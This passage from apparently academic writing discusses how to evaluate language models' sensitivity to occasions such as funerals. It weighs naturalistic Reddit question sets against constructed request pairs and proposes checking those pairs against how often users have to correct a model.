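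Real conversations, however, have no agreed right answers, as Pawar and colleagues point out about the 376,000 questions they collected from Reddit. They could compare different models' answers to the same question, but they could not compare countries, because people in different countries ask about different things. If a model did worse on questions about funerals than on questions about birthdays in such a collection, the cause could be the occasion, the users or the length of their messages.

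Important occasions are also rare. If 1% of requests concern a funeral, 1,000 requests will include about ten, and a model that gets all ten wrong can still score 99%. Yerukola and colleagues had similar difficulty finding real photographs that showed the norms they were testing.

The two approaches work better together. Researchers can take a real request, with the user's permission, and change only the detail that reveals the occasion, which gives them a pair of requests with mostly natural wording. They can then check whether results on such pairs predict behaviour in ordinary use, such as how often users have to write "No, it's for his funeral." If models that do well on the pairs need such corrections as often as other models, the pairs are measuring skill at puzzles, and researchers should replace them.
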